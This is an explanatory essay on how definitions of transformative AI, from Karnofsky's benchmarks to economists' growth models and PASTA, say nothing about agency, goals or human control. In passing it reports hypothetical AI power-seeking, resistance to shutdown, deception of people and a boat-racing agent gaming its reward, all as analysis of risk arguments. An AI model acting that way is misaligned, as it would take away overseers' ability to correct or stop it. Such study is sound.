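# How definitions of transformative AI stay silent on agency, goals and control

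## Defining an AI system by its effects

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Economists, forecasters and policy researchers now use it too, often when discussing whether AI could kill most of humanity or permanently strip people of power. The term defines AI by its effects on the world and does not specify how the AI works, how it behaves, or what, if anything, it is trying to achieve.

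### Effects and makeup

Many different causes can produce the same effect, so a description of the effect does not single out the cause. "A drug that cures malaria", for example, describes both quinine and artemisinin, which are chemically unrelated. Someone who knows only that a bottle holds a drug that cures malaria knows something important, but still cannot work out the dose, the side effects or whether a pregnant woman may take it.

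An AI system's effects also depend on its surroundings, so two copies of the same software could differ in whether they are transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) gives the example of surveillance. A government with enough money can already watch its population on a large scale, and this might irreversibly change how far authoritarian states can suppress dissent. According to the paper, whether that happens depends more on politics than on technology.

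Both styles of definition are common in writing about AI. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from a legal research institute, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. People who want to build AI tend to define it from the "inside", by its technical form or the route to it, while people who study its consequences tend to define it from the "outside", by its impact on society. "Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) are defined by form. Transformative AI is defined by impact, which sets aside the philosophical question of what form the AI takes and the engineering question of how to build it.

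A label such as AGI does not show whether its definition describes the system itself or only its effects. *AGI*, a short briefing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the 2018 charter of the AI company OpenAI, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition includes the claim that the system is autonomous. The briefing also lists a definition of AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in profits, which would fit either an autonomous system or a very popular tool.

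### Why writers wanted another term

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Karnofsky took his definition of AGI from Wikipedia, which described it as a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Both definitions compare AI with the whole range of human thought. Karnofsky, however, was helping to decide where money should go, so he wanted to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply. That didn't depend on whether an AI would have human-like consciousness or emotions, and the term "transformative AI" let him set that dispute aside.

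It also let him count AI as transformative even if it beats people in only a few fields. One of his examples is a system that speeds up research by reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments. Another is a system that greatly reduces the labour of interpreting surveillance data, though he said whether this counted would depend on how it played out. He wanted to include such systems because their benefits and risks could differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention. Another reason was that his forecast of when transformative AI might arrive relied on there being many paths to it, some of which would not require copying most of what a human brain does.

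Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reached a similar view from a policy perspective, arguing that the older terms are poorly defined and do not necessarily track what matters most for society. Nuclear weapons are a historical parallel, since they transformed warfare and international relations despite having far fewer uses than electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also saw the breadth of "transformative AI" as a limitation as well as a strength, because people who use the term often leave unclear what they would count as transformative. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024), in *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, prefer the term precisely because it makes no broad assumptions about the characteristics an AI must have to change society.

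### Agency, goals and the rest in plain words

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe often rely on characteristics such as agency and goals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) analyzes these arguments at length and gives the fullest account of those characteristics.

Carlsmith defines agency mainly in terms of planning. An agentic system makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. Someone who wants to go to New York buys a ticket, checks when the flight leaves and gets up early to pack. Each step makes sense only given a model of how tickets, flights and alarm clocks help a person get there. A thermostat also brings about a result quite reliably, but it doesn't plan, because it doesn't compare courses of action. Writing a business plan at a user's request doesn't make a program agentic either. The program would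 have to produce the plan to promote an objective of its own.

Other definitions require more than certain effects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves "AI agent" for systems that plan, adapt over several uncertain steps and act on their environment "with little to no human oversight". This makes limited supervision part of the definition of agency. Carlsmith separates the two, and allows that a system that can only answer questions might still plan. His version is more useful for analyzing arguments because it lets us consider whether a system plans separately from whether anyone is watching it.

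A *goal* is the outcome that a plan serves, and it stays fixed when the plan changes. If a woman finds a bakery shut and walks on to the next one, her goal is bread, and the first shop was only a means to it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out that the relevant question is whether the finished AI system itself has goals, not whether its developers do or whether its training used a reward signal. They think the assumption that it will have goals may deserve further scrutiny.

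*Misalignment* is unintended behaviour that comes from a system's objectives rather than from a lack of skill. Carlsmith compares two employees, one who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company. The employer intended neither, but only the thief is competently doing something the employer does not want done. Bales and colleagues describe a system whose designers wanted it to win a boat-racing video game. They rewarded it for in-game points, and it learnt to steer in circles that kept the points coming. Some writers use the word more loosely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any propensity of an AI to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

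*Power-seeking* means trying to gain or keep things that help with almost any objective, such as money, influence or freedom from interference. A manager seeks power when she fights for a bigger budget before deciding what to spend it on. Bales and colleagues imagine an AI whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Even this AI could seek power, because money would pay for research assistants and computers.

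To act on that logic, though, a system would need some grasp of its own position. Carlsmith calls this *strategic awareness*. A planner has it if its model of the world is good enough to answer, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. (When such a planner also has advanced capabilities, Carlsmith calls it an APS system.)

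The last property, *human control*, belongs to people, not the machine. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal controls the car only if the pedal works, she notices the danger, and she presses in time. Bengio and colleagues similarly define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that much of the writing on "loss of control" never establishes what control is. They offer a broader account in which being in control means setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. By that standard, people can lose control of things they care about, such as their food supply, without any AI gaining it. That is a real worry, but it is different from whether anybody could correct or switch off a particular system. "Human control" is best kept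 for the ability to correct and switch off a system, so that readers can tell the two worries apart.

### How the properties come apart

Existing machines show that these properties need not occur together, although they usually do in people. An adult who can plan a career, for example, also knows that an employer can end it, and has some idea of what money and allies are useful for.

AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Carlsmith counts it as a planner. It looks ahead through possible moves and chooses among them by how well they serve the aim of winning. But he says AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the Go board. A chess program's model is similarly limited. It includes bishops and pawns but not engineers or an electricity supply, so the program could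 not form a plan to prevent a shutdown, however good at chess it became.

Surveillance software can have a large effect on a society without having any goals of its own. Imagine a program that matches faces in street-camera footage to the photographs on identity cards. Each match is a single calculation, and the program neither compares courses of action nor pursues anything. A government that ran it on every street could still identify everyone who attended a protest, and after some years there might be no protests. Officials would supply all the goals and do all the planning. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that effects of this sort fall far short of an industrial revolution, so the example does not show that a tool without goals would ever be transformative in the full sense. Whether people can stop the system may also depend on which people are meant, since officials could switch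 the cameras off but citizens could not. Chin and colleagues make the general point that control is always relative to someone.

An AI system can also be misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith describes an AI that runs an electrical grid and should supply two towns but, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. People might die as a result. But the system does not break into other computers to improve its calculations or resist the engineers who come to take it offline, so they can contain the harm once they notice it.

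People can lose the ability to stop a technology even when nothing opposes them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that trying to eliminate electricity today would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Electricity has no goals, but people have built too much that depends on it.

### Silence and the bridging premise

Does a given definition of transformative AI settle whether the AI plans, what it aims at, whether it understands its own situation, and whether people can stop it?

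A definition that doesn't mention agency, goals or control leaves those questions open, just as "a drug that cures malaria" leaves open whether the drug has side effects. Omitting them is not in itself a mistake. A definition that required agency would have excluded the surveillance tools and narrow scientific systems that Karnofsky wanted to include, and it would have made forecasts of large economic change depend on an unrelated dispute about machine planning.

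An argument goes wrong when a later step assumes a property that the definition doesn't include. For example, someone might infer that an AI will resist attempts to switch it off because it will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The conclusion might be true, but to resist, the AI would have to plan, have an objective that a shutdown would frustrate, and understand that a shutdown was possible. The size of its impact establishes none of this. A *bridging premise* is a further claim that connects the AI's impact to the missing property. One example is "Any AI with that much impact would have to be a planner." A weaker one is "The training methods that produce such an AI will probably also give it goals of its own," since it makes goals only probable.

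How much depends on the bridge is easy to see with a little arithmetic. Let T stand for "the AI is transformative", A for "it has the dangerous properties" and C for "catastrophe follows". Then

P(C given T) = P(C given T and A) × P(A given T) + P(C given T without A) × P(not A given T).

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a transformative system has the properties and 1% if it does not. Someone who thinks 90% of possible transformative systems would have them would estimate the risk at about 18%. Someone who thinks 30% would have them would estimate it at just under 7%. The two can agree on what "transformative" means and still reach these different estimates, because the definition does not specify what share of transformative systems would have the properties.

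Carlsmith grants that the AI of interest could be defined as AI that causes a catastrophe, without mentioning agency or objectives, but this definition would give no reason to expect such behaviour. He says something similar about transformation. An AI that disempowered everyone would certainly be transformative, but the transformation would be "the result, not the cause", and the result is what needs predicting.

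Bengio and colleagues write that a severe loss of control would require AI systems to have capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the access and opportunity to do so. Knowing that a system is transformative bears mainly on the first condition, and only in part. A system could transform medicine or manufacturing without being good at evading oversight, which is one of the capabilities they list.

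## The Industrial Revolution benchmark and its growth-rate version

Karnofsky's 2016 post gives a rough and a more detailed definition of transformative AI, and both compare AI to historical events. He chose the agricultural revolution, when people began to settle and farm, and the industrial revolution because he thought they had changed human life the most. Later writers wanted something easier to forecast, so they replaced the comparison with a number, usually a rate of economic growth. The number is more precise but adds no information about agency, goals or human control.

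### The rough definition

AI is transformative in the rough sense if it "precipitates a transition" comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. To meet this definition, AI must bring about the transition, but it doesn't have to intend it or carry it out. The steam engine helped bring about the industrial revolution, though people did all the planning.

A boom or crisis alone would not count as a "transition", because Karnofsky chose his two benchmarks for having changed the nature of civilisation fundamentally and permanently. "Comparable" sets the size of the change without giving a unit. The definition leaves the direction open, so a transition would count whether it made everyone rich or left most people destitute.

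He sketched two ways it could happen. AI might outperform people in a wide range of jobs and so transform the economy, or it might contribute so much to science and engineering that some other technology arrived far sooner than expected. He thought such a transition possible partly because the earlier revolutions seem to have come from new technologies and ideas that people developed using their intelligence. If machines could supply the intelligence, something similar might happen again. This reasoning concerns how much intelligence is available, so it applies equally to AI that acts only on request and AI that pursues its own projects.

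### The detailed definition

Karnofsky added a detailed definition because the rough one leaves so much to judgement. AI meets the detailed definition if it fits at least one of three descriptions, which concern research, jobs and AI-centred technology.

The research description covers AI systems that can perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, "unaided by humans", in developing some other technology. People must eventually credit that technology as the most significant driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions. The description therefore combines an ability with a result that may take decades to appear. If an AI could develop cheap fusion power by itself, historians would still have to wait to see whether fusion caused a transition that large.

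Karnofsky uses "unaided" to mean that AI systems could do the work without people, which distinguishes them from the systems that existed in 2016. He notes that they wouldn't necessarily work alone, since human scientists might complement them and the two together might progress faster than the AI alone. An AI could therefore fit the research description whether people approve every experiment in the laboratory or nobody supervises it.

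The phrase "all the necessary functions of human scientists" comes closer to saying something about agency. Scientists choose questions, design experiments and change course when the results surprise them. A single system that could do all of this would look a good deal like what Carlsmith calls a planner. But the description refers to "AI systems" in the plural, so several programs might each perform some of the functions. Even a planner might plan only in pursuit of the project that people gave it. Going from "can do a scientist's work" to "has objectives of its own" takes a further premise. (Karnofsky later gave the automation of research its own name, PASTA.)

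The jobs description is the most exact. It covers AI systems that can perform the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide, over half of total world wages, or both. The systems must do so unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. The date keeps the threshold fixed as jobs change, and the cost condition excludes systems that can do the work but are far more expensive than human workers.

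Counting jobs can give a different result from counting wages. If the world had only ten workers, with six farm labourers earning $2,000 a year each and four office workers earning $20,000 each, AI that could do only the office work would cover 40% of the jobs but 87% of the wages, so it would qualify on wages. AI that could do only the farm work would qualify on jobs, with 60% of the jobs and 13% of the wages.

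AI would fit this description as soon as it could do the work, even if no employer had yet used it. Karnofsky thought this ability would probably be enough for a major economic transformation, but the description does not require one. It also does not specify who assigns the tasks. A bookkeeping program that waits for the next invoice and a system that runs the whole firm could both do a bookkeeper's job.

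The technology description covers surveillance, autonomous weapons or any other AI-centred technology that becomes the most significant driver of a transition on the required scale. In this description AI is part of the technology that changes the world, whereas in the research description it helps to invent something else. "Autonomous" appears only in the example of weapons, and "other AI-centric technology" also counts, so a system under close human direction could qualify if its effects were large enough.

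Karnofsky points out that neither definition strictly implies the other. AI that could do most jobs would meet the detailed definition even if every government banned it and nothing changed. He expected the two to agree in most cases, and used the detailed one to forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. That figure is the probability that certain abilities or effects will exist, not the probability of catastrophe. He stated that the post did not discuss the potential risks of AI or how to reduce them, and left those topics for later.

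### How large a change has to be

Readers tended to underestimate the scale of change that the comparison implies. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) wrote that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, partly because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or what people call the second and third industrial revolutions.

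Muehlhauser also clarified that Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that the impact would be more or less locked in by 2036, the end of Karnofsky's 20 years. It did not necessarily expect the full impact to have arrived by then.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four definitions in use and found all of them ambiguous. One, by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, refers to AI that could lead to radical changes in "welfare, wealth or power". It does mention power, but a radical change in power could mean that one government dominates the others or that machines dominate everybody.

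They proposed to separate three levels:

| Level | What the AI has the potential to cause | Historical comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
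| Radically transformative | Change that is also extreme enough to alter measures of human progress radically, or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's transformative AI therefore belongs at the radical level, while much of what companies and governments call transformative belongs at a lower one. An argument can go wrong if it uses evidence about one level to support a conclusion about another. For example, widespread use of AI in offices might show that AI is becoming as important as electricity, even if its effects are still far short of an industrial revolution.

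Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that the boundaries between their levels are debatable, because surveillance that entrenched an authoritarian government might affect far more than one domain. They also observe that past radical transformations seem to have come from clusters of technologies and other changes in society, rather than from a single technology. AI might repeat this pattern, since it is a general method that yields many technologies, such as language processing and robotics. Their radical level could be reached by many separate services that together perform most economically relevant work, or by a single system with human-level intelligence. If hundreds of separate services caused the change, the question "What does the transformative AI want?" might have no answer, because it would not refer to any single system.

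### Why irreversible change is not loss of control

All three levels require practical irreversibility. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone consider a change practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. They connect this with "lock-in", which happens when people rely on a technology so widely that changing course becomes extremely difficult. Their mildest example is the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878. Many people now consider its layout inferior, but hardly anyone switches.

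This is compatible with keeping control of the technology, as electricity shows. People now depend on electricity too heavily to give it up, but they can still correct and stop the particular machines that supply it. The engineers who run a power grid can disconnect a town, shut down a faulty generator or replace a coal plant with wind turbines.

Control can also fail without any lasting change. Suppose a bank cannot stop a faulty trading program for an afternoon and loses a great deal of money. By the next week, the staff have replaced the program and the market has returned to normal.

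An AI that permanently took power from people would meet the criterion of practically irreversible change, but so would a harmless technology that everybody had come to depend on. Some writers argue that dependence on AI could itself erode people's influence over time ("gradual disempowerment"), but that is a further claim about institutions and doesn't follow from irreversibility.

### Cotra's tenfold acceleration

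In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as software, either one program or a collection, with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution had. She measured that impact by the growth rate of gross world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year. The rate rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, transformative AI is software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, she said she used this tenfold increase as her measure in practice.

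The world economy now grows by about 2–3% a year, so the definition requires 20–30%. Open Philanthropy's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* quotes her definition in that form. Doubling times make the size of the jump easier to see. An economy that grows at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth per year | Years until output doubles | Output after 20 years, if it starts at 1 |
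| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (before 1700) | 693 | 1.02 |
| 1% (after 1850) | 70 | 1.2 |
| 3% (roughly today) | 23 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 38 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 190 |

An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing 30% a year doubles in less than three. Cotra herself called 30% growth a very extreme standard and said most economists would consider even 6% implausible for this century.

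Under her definition, the software must produce this acceleration *if people use it everywhere it would be profitable to use*, so a program could qualify even if a law barred every office from using it. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* instead defines transformative AI by its observed economic impact, on the grounds that success in the world might require tasks that nobody has thought to test.

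The choice of definition affects what we can infer about human control from the label. Suppose governments recognise that a very capable system is dangerous and keep it locked away. By Cotra's definition, the system is transformative and people control it. By the observed-impact definition, it never becomes transformative, because people held it back. Since the second definition excludes such systems, all the AI it counts as transformative will be in wide use, but that doesn't show that people were unable to stop it.

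A growth-rate benchmark also excludes some AI that Karnofsky wanted to include. For example, a surveillance system that kept a dictatorship in power for centuries might be the main cause of an enormous political transition, and growth might fall as a result.

AI could cause human extinction without ever meeting the growth test. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario in which growth climbs steadily from about 2% a year to 18% by 2045. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who mainly expects the economy to keep growing at 5% a year until the day when "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". If he were right, an AI could kill everyone without the economy ever having grown at 20% a year, and a forecaster who watched only the growth figures would have no warning. Rapid growth is therefore not necessary for catastrophe, and it is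 not obviously sufficient either.

### Definitions from the economics of transformative AI

Economists took up the term in earnest in 2025 and 2026, and they don't agree on the threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that increases the growth of total factor productivity by at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy gets out of a given amount of labour and capital. METR lists a threshold of 10% world growth from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, though as a definition of AGI.

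*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an "extreme" scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The paper describes these effects as transformative, though 15% would fall short of Cotra's threshold. It also says that its framework omits catastrophic risks, which could be important in any of its scenarios. The "extreme" scenario is therefore not an estimate of how dangerous AI might become.

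Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the factor of ten to research, counting AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times faster on some outcome. The outcome might be as broad as economy-wide productivity or as narrow as survival with a particular heart condition. In his model, a research project consists of many tasks, and slow tasks hold up the quick ones. He often represents this with the harmonic mean, an average that the smallest values dominate.

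Suppose that machines account for a third of research spending and that AI becomes infinitely good at every task it performs. If ρ is the share of present human research tasks that people still have to do, research speeds up by at most

1 / (⅔ × ρ)².

If AI takes over a quarter of the tasks, ρ is 0.75 and progress becomes four times faster. If it takes over 90%, progress becomes 225 times faster. To reach the tenfold threshold, AI must be able to do about half the tasks, no matter how intelligent it is.

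Benjamin Jones considers what Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a brilliant AI, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. If more than half of researchers' tasks required physical experiments or other work outside a computer, these AIs would not be transformative by Jones's definition. A shortage of laboratory equipment would exclude them, though it would not affect whether they had goals or whether anybody could switch them off.

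Other economists use the same picture to describe transformative AI. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recall offering it to the speakers at a 2025 conference and asking them to assume that such technology exists. So "transformative AI" can refer to an effect in one economics paper and to a capability in the next, and a set of geniuses might meet one definition but not the other. Even the capability definition describes how well and how fast the systems work, not whether the geniuses choose their own projects.

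### AI workers in a growth model

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the models behind forecasts of very fast growth. They define transformative AI by its role in production, as AI that allows capital (machines and software) to substitute for labour closely enough to drive growth on its own. Capital can't do this at present. For example, a factory that doubles its machines without hiring anyone soon runs out of people to operate them.

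A simple model shows what would change. It follows one of theirs for production and adds an equation for research:

Output = A × K^α × (L + M)^(1 − α)

New ideas per year = c × A^φ × (S + N)

In these equations A is the level of technology, K is equipment, L is the number of human workers and S is the number of human researchers. AI counts as M extra workers and N extra researchers, based on how many people's work it can do. The exponent α measures how much equipment matters compared with labour and is about one third, while φ determines whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The constant c only sets the scale.

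Suppose a country has 100 million workers and adds AI that does the work of 900 million more. Its labour input rises tenfold. If equipment stays the same, output rises by a factor of only 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, because many of the new workers lack tools. Once the country has built ten times as much equipment, output reaches ten times its original level, but this gain happens only once.

Growth continues if AI workers can produce more AI workers. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with the extreme case in which machines can do everything people do. If each machine produces enough in a year to build one copy of itself, society invests a quarter of its output in new machines, and 5% of machines wear out annually, then the stock of machines grows by 25% − 5% = 20% a year. Output eventually grows at the same rate, which is within Cotra's range. Human labour's share of income falls towards zero.

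The example involves no new discoveries. Output grows because there are more machines, each as productive as before, so total factor productivity stops growing once machines do nearly all the work. This economy could count as transformed under Cotra's definition but fail Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's test.

The research equation makes growth even faster if N is large, because better technology lets each machine build more than one copy of itself. But Trammell and Korinek find that automating production raises growth more reliably than automating research alone, which might have limits that extra researchers can't remove.

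Trammell and Korinek add a fixed resource to the model to address the objection that land and minerals would run out first. If such resources account for 5% of income, growth settles at 1/0.05, or 20, times the rate at which technology improves. Technology that improved by 1% a year would then support 20% growth, compared with about 1.5% in an economy where capital earns a third of income and labour can't be automated. A fixed resource would therefore stop growth from accelerating without limit, but would still allow a tenfold increase in the growth rate.

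None of the terms in the equations describes who directs the AI workers or what they are trying to achieve. M is a quantity of work. Suppose two countries each have AI equivalent to 900 million workers. In one, every AI worker is a program that completes a task for a human manager and then stops. In the other, AI systems run the companies, pursue objectives that nobody chose and would resist being shut down. If both countries produce the same goods, M and output are the same in both.

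Economists treat human labour the same way. L would have the same value for 100 million free employees as for 100 million forced labourers, though the difference would matter to a historian. Economists leave out workers' wishes because they are trying to explain how much an economy produces, which they can usually do without that information.

The models do contain assumptions that bear on control. To work out how many robots an economy builds, Trammell and Korinek assume that capital goes wherever it produces most. They also assume that investors own the machines and decide whether to consume or reinvest what the AI workers produce. If AI systems kept that output for their own projects, the economy might grow just as fast while people got nothing. A forecast of rapid growth from such a model is therefore no evidence that people would stay in charge, because human control is one of the model's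 assumptions.

Trammell and Korinek do mention human oversight in their discussion of wages. They cite a conjecture that people may remain in demand for a few services after full automation, such as childcare, sport, religious services and overseeing the values of AI. Here oversight is a job that someone might still pay for, but the wage wouldn't show whether the overseers could stop anything.

### Danger as a separate parameter

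Economists who want to study catastrophe have to add it to the model. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) assumes that AI raises the growth rate to g, which he sets at 10% a year, and carries a yearly probability δ of ending human existence. If society uses the AI for T years, consumption per person is multiplied by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). He then asks how long society should keep using it.

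Each additional year of using AI brings growth of g and a risk δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Charles Jones divides the value of a year of life by what a person consumes in a year. For the United States today, he uses about $250,000 and $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. Society should stop using AI when the ratio reaches g/δ.

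With a risk of 1% a year, g/δ is 10, so society should continue until the ratio has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (economists call this logarithmic utility), society should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and there would be a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. If well-being instead has a ceiling, then in one standard version society should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk of extinction.

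A small change in δ, a number that Charles Jones describes as "completely made up", matters just as much. If δ is 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all. The growth rate in this example is still 10%, so the same economic prospect justifies either 40 years of use or none, depending on δ.

In another version of the model, the risk comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. With 10% growth and a ceiling on well-being, society should accept a risk of at most about 5%. Even infinite consumption would raise this limit only to about 7%. If the AI also halved the yearly death rate, the limit for 10% growth would rise to 29%, since longer lives compensate for the risk of death more directly than money does. The model calculates only how much risk is worth accepting and does not estimate the actual risk.

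Charles Jones writes that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the same situation where it raises living standards most. This link between growth and danger may well be real, but it comes from his discussion, not his equations. In the equations, using AI for longer brings more growth and more risk, but the sizes of g and δ are independent. Someone who thinks AI will remain an obedient tool can set δ close to zero and keep 10% growth. Yudkowsky's expectation would mean ordinary growth and a very high δ.

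The wider literature also treats growth and risk separately. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys the growth models and describes work on risk as a second strand. The research agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues lists economic growth, decision-making power and safety risks as three of its nine "Grand Challenges". Separating growth from risk is sensible because they require different evidence. Data on investment and automation can help to estimate g, but choosing between a δ of 1% and 2% would require knowing whether the AI plans, what it aims at and whether people could stop it in time.

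## Automating science and technology as a definition

*Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) developed the research description in Karnofsky's 2016 post into a separate definition. It introduced PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", meaning AI systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky no longer required that people eventually credit the resulting technology with a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. Because PASTA is defined by what it can do, he had to argue separately that it would be transformative.

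As in 2016, Karnofsky wanted to avoid disputes about AGI, and he thought something narrower could still make this century the most important in history.

### More ideas, more AI researchers

Karnofsky argues that a shortage of human minds limits progress. Computers in 2021 helped with research but couldn't do everything that new ideas require, so progress still depended on people, whose numbers grow slowly. AI systems that could do this research could also make copies of themselves and run at different speeds. Some of their ideas would be about how to build better or cheaper AI researchers, so more ideas would lead to more AI researchers, which would in turn produce more ideas.

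Suppose a company can afford to run 1,000 AI researchers, and in a year they find a way to halve the cost of running one. The same budget then pays for 2,000. The time needed for the next halving depends on how much harder it is to find. The table compares the AI researchers, whose number doubles after every halving, with a fixed group of 1,000 human researchers working on the same problems.

| Effort each halving takes | Months per halving, AI researchers | Months per halving, human researchers |
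| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the last | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Twice the last | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| Four times the last | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 12, 48, 192, 768 |

After the first halving, the AI researchers are always faster than the fixed human staff. But their progress speeds up only if each discovery takes less than twice the effort of the last. Karnofsky thinks that AI only as good as people at making more AI researchers could cause explosive progress. He leaves open whether the systems would also edit their own "minds" and set off an "intelligence explosion".

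The loop continues only if each saving is spent on more researchers. The arithmetic is the same whether a finance department does this every quarter or the AI does it without asking for approval.

### Where the objectives come from

PASTA can be a single system or a collection of systems that do the work between them. Karnofsky doesn't expect a single, deliberate project to build it. He expects many kinds of AI, each with its own source of revenue, to take on more and more research tasks until some set of them can do everything that used to require a person. For convenience he sometimes refers to such a set in the singular. That makes it easy to picture PASTA as one mind with one aim, which the definition doesn't require. (Cotra, by contrast, later imagined a single "scientist model".)

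He is similarly careful about goals, writing that PASTA systems "could have objectives of their own", but only "depending on the details" of how developers train them. He contrasts Deep Blue, a chess program that followed rules its programmers had written, with AlphaZero, which learnt from the results of games against itself. He suggests that people might train PASTA by trial and error too. In a deliberately unrealistic version, an AI plays a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement", in which it downloads papers and designs experiments while human judges rate its progress. More realistically, developers would train different AIs to write papers, check them for errors or manage other AIs.

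Karnofsky warns that developers who trained PASTA this way might know very little about its inner workings, because they would have selected it for its results without designing its reasoning. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet many people care more about status or enjoyment. An AI might likewise learn to pursue something its developers never intended, and they might not notice.

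He gives three examples. An AI trained to advance science might seek to fill the galaxy with settlements devoted to research. One trained to make money or amass power might go on seeking both. One that found it got good ratings whenever it gained control of more electricity might start to pursue electricity for its own sake. AIs with such objectives might try to deceive and defeat people, or fight one another.

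A simple substitution shows how little of this depends on the definition. Replace the research AI with one trained by trial and error to trade shares, and the argument for unintended objectives works just as well. Now keep the research AI but suppose that programmers wrote out all its rules by hand, as they did for Deep Blue. It would still be PASTA, but Karnofsky's reason for expecting hidden objectives would be gone. (Nobody expects to build it that way, which is why the training argument deserves a serious answer.)

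The capability this definition describes contributes to the danger, because an AI that could do all of science might be able to invent weapons or outwit the people trying to stop it. Karnofsky points out that humans could also use such weapons for their own purposes. That danger wouldn't require the AI to have any objectives.

### What each step of research requires

A project to find a malaria drug might begin with reading earlier studies and proposing a compound that could work. Someone then designs an experiment, runs it, evaluates the results and chooses what to study next. The table shows what an AI would need in order to do one of these steps while people did the rest.

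| Step | Long-range planning | Knowledge of its own situation | Authority over resources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | No | No | Access to papers |
| Hypothesis | No | No | No |
| Experiment design | As far as the end of the experiment | No | No, if people approve the design |
| Execution | Little, unless something goes wrong | Some, if it must manage its own computing time | Equipment, materials or computing time |
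| Evaluation | No | No | Access to the data |
| Choice of the next question | Often | No | Only if its choice is final |

A program could read 10,000 papers and return a ranked list of compounds without planning how the list will be used. Designing an experiment takes more foresight, because researchers can't add a control group after the trial is over. But the plan for the experiment ends with the trial, and the AI doesn't need a goal for how the drug is used.

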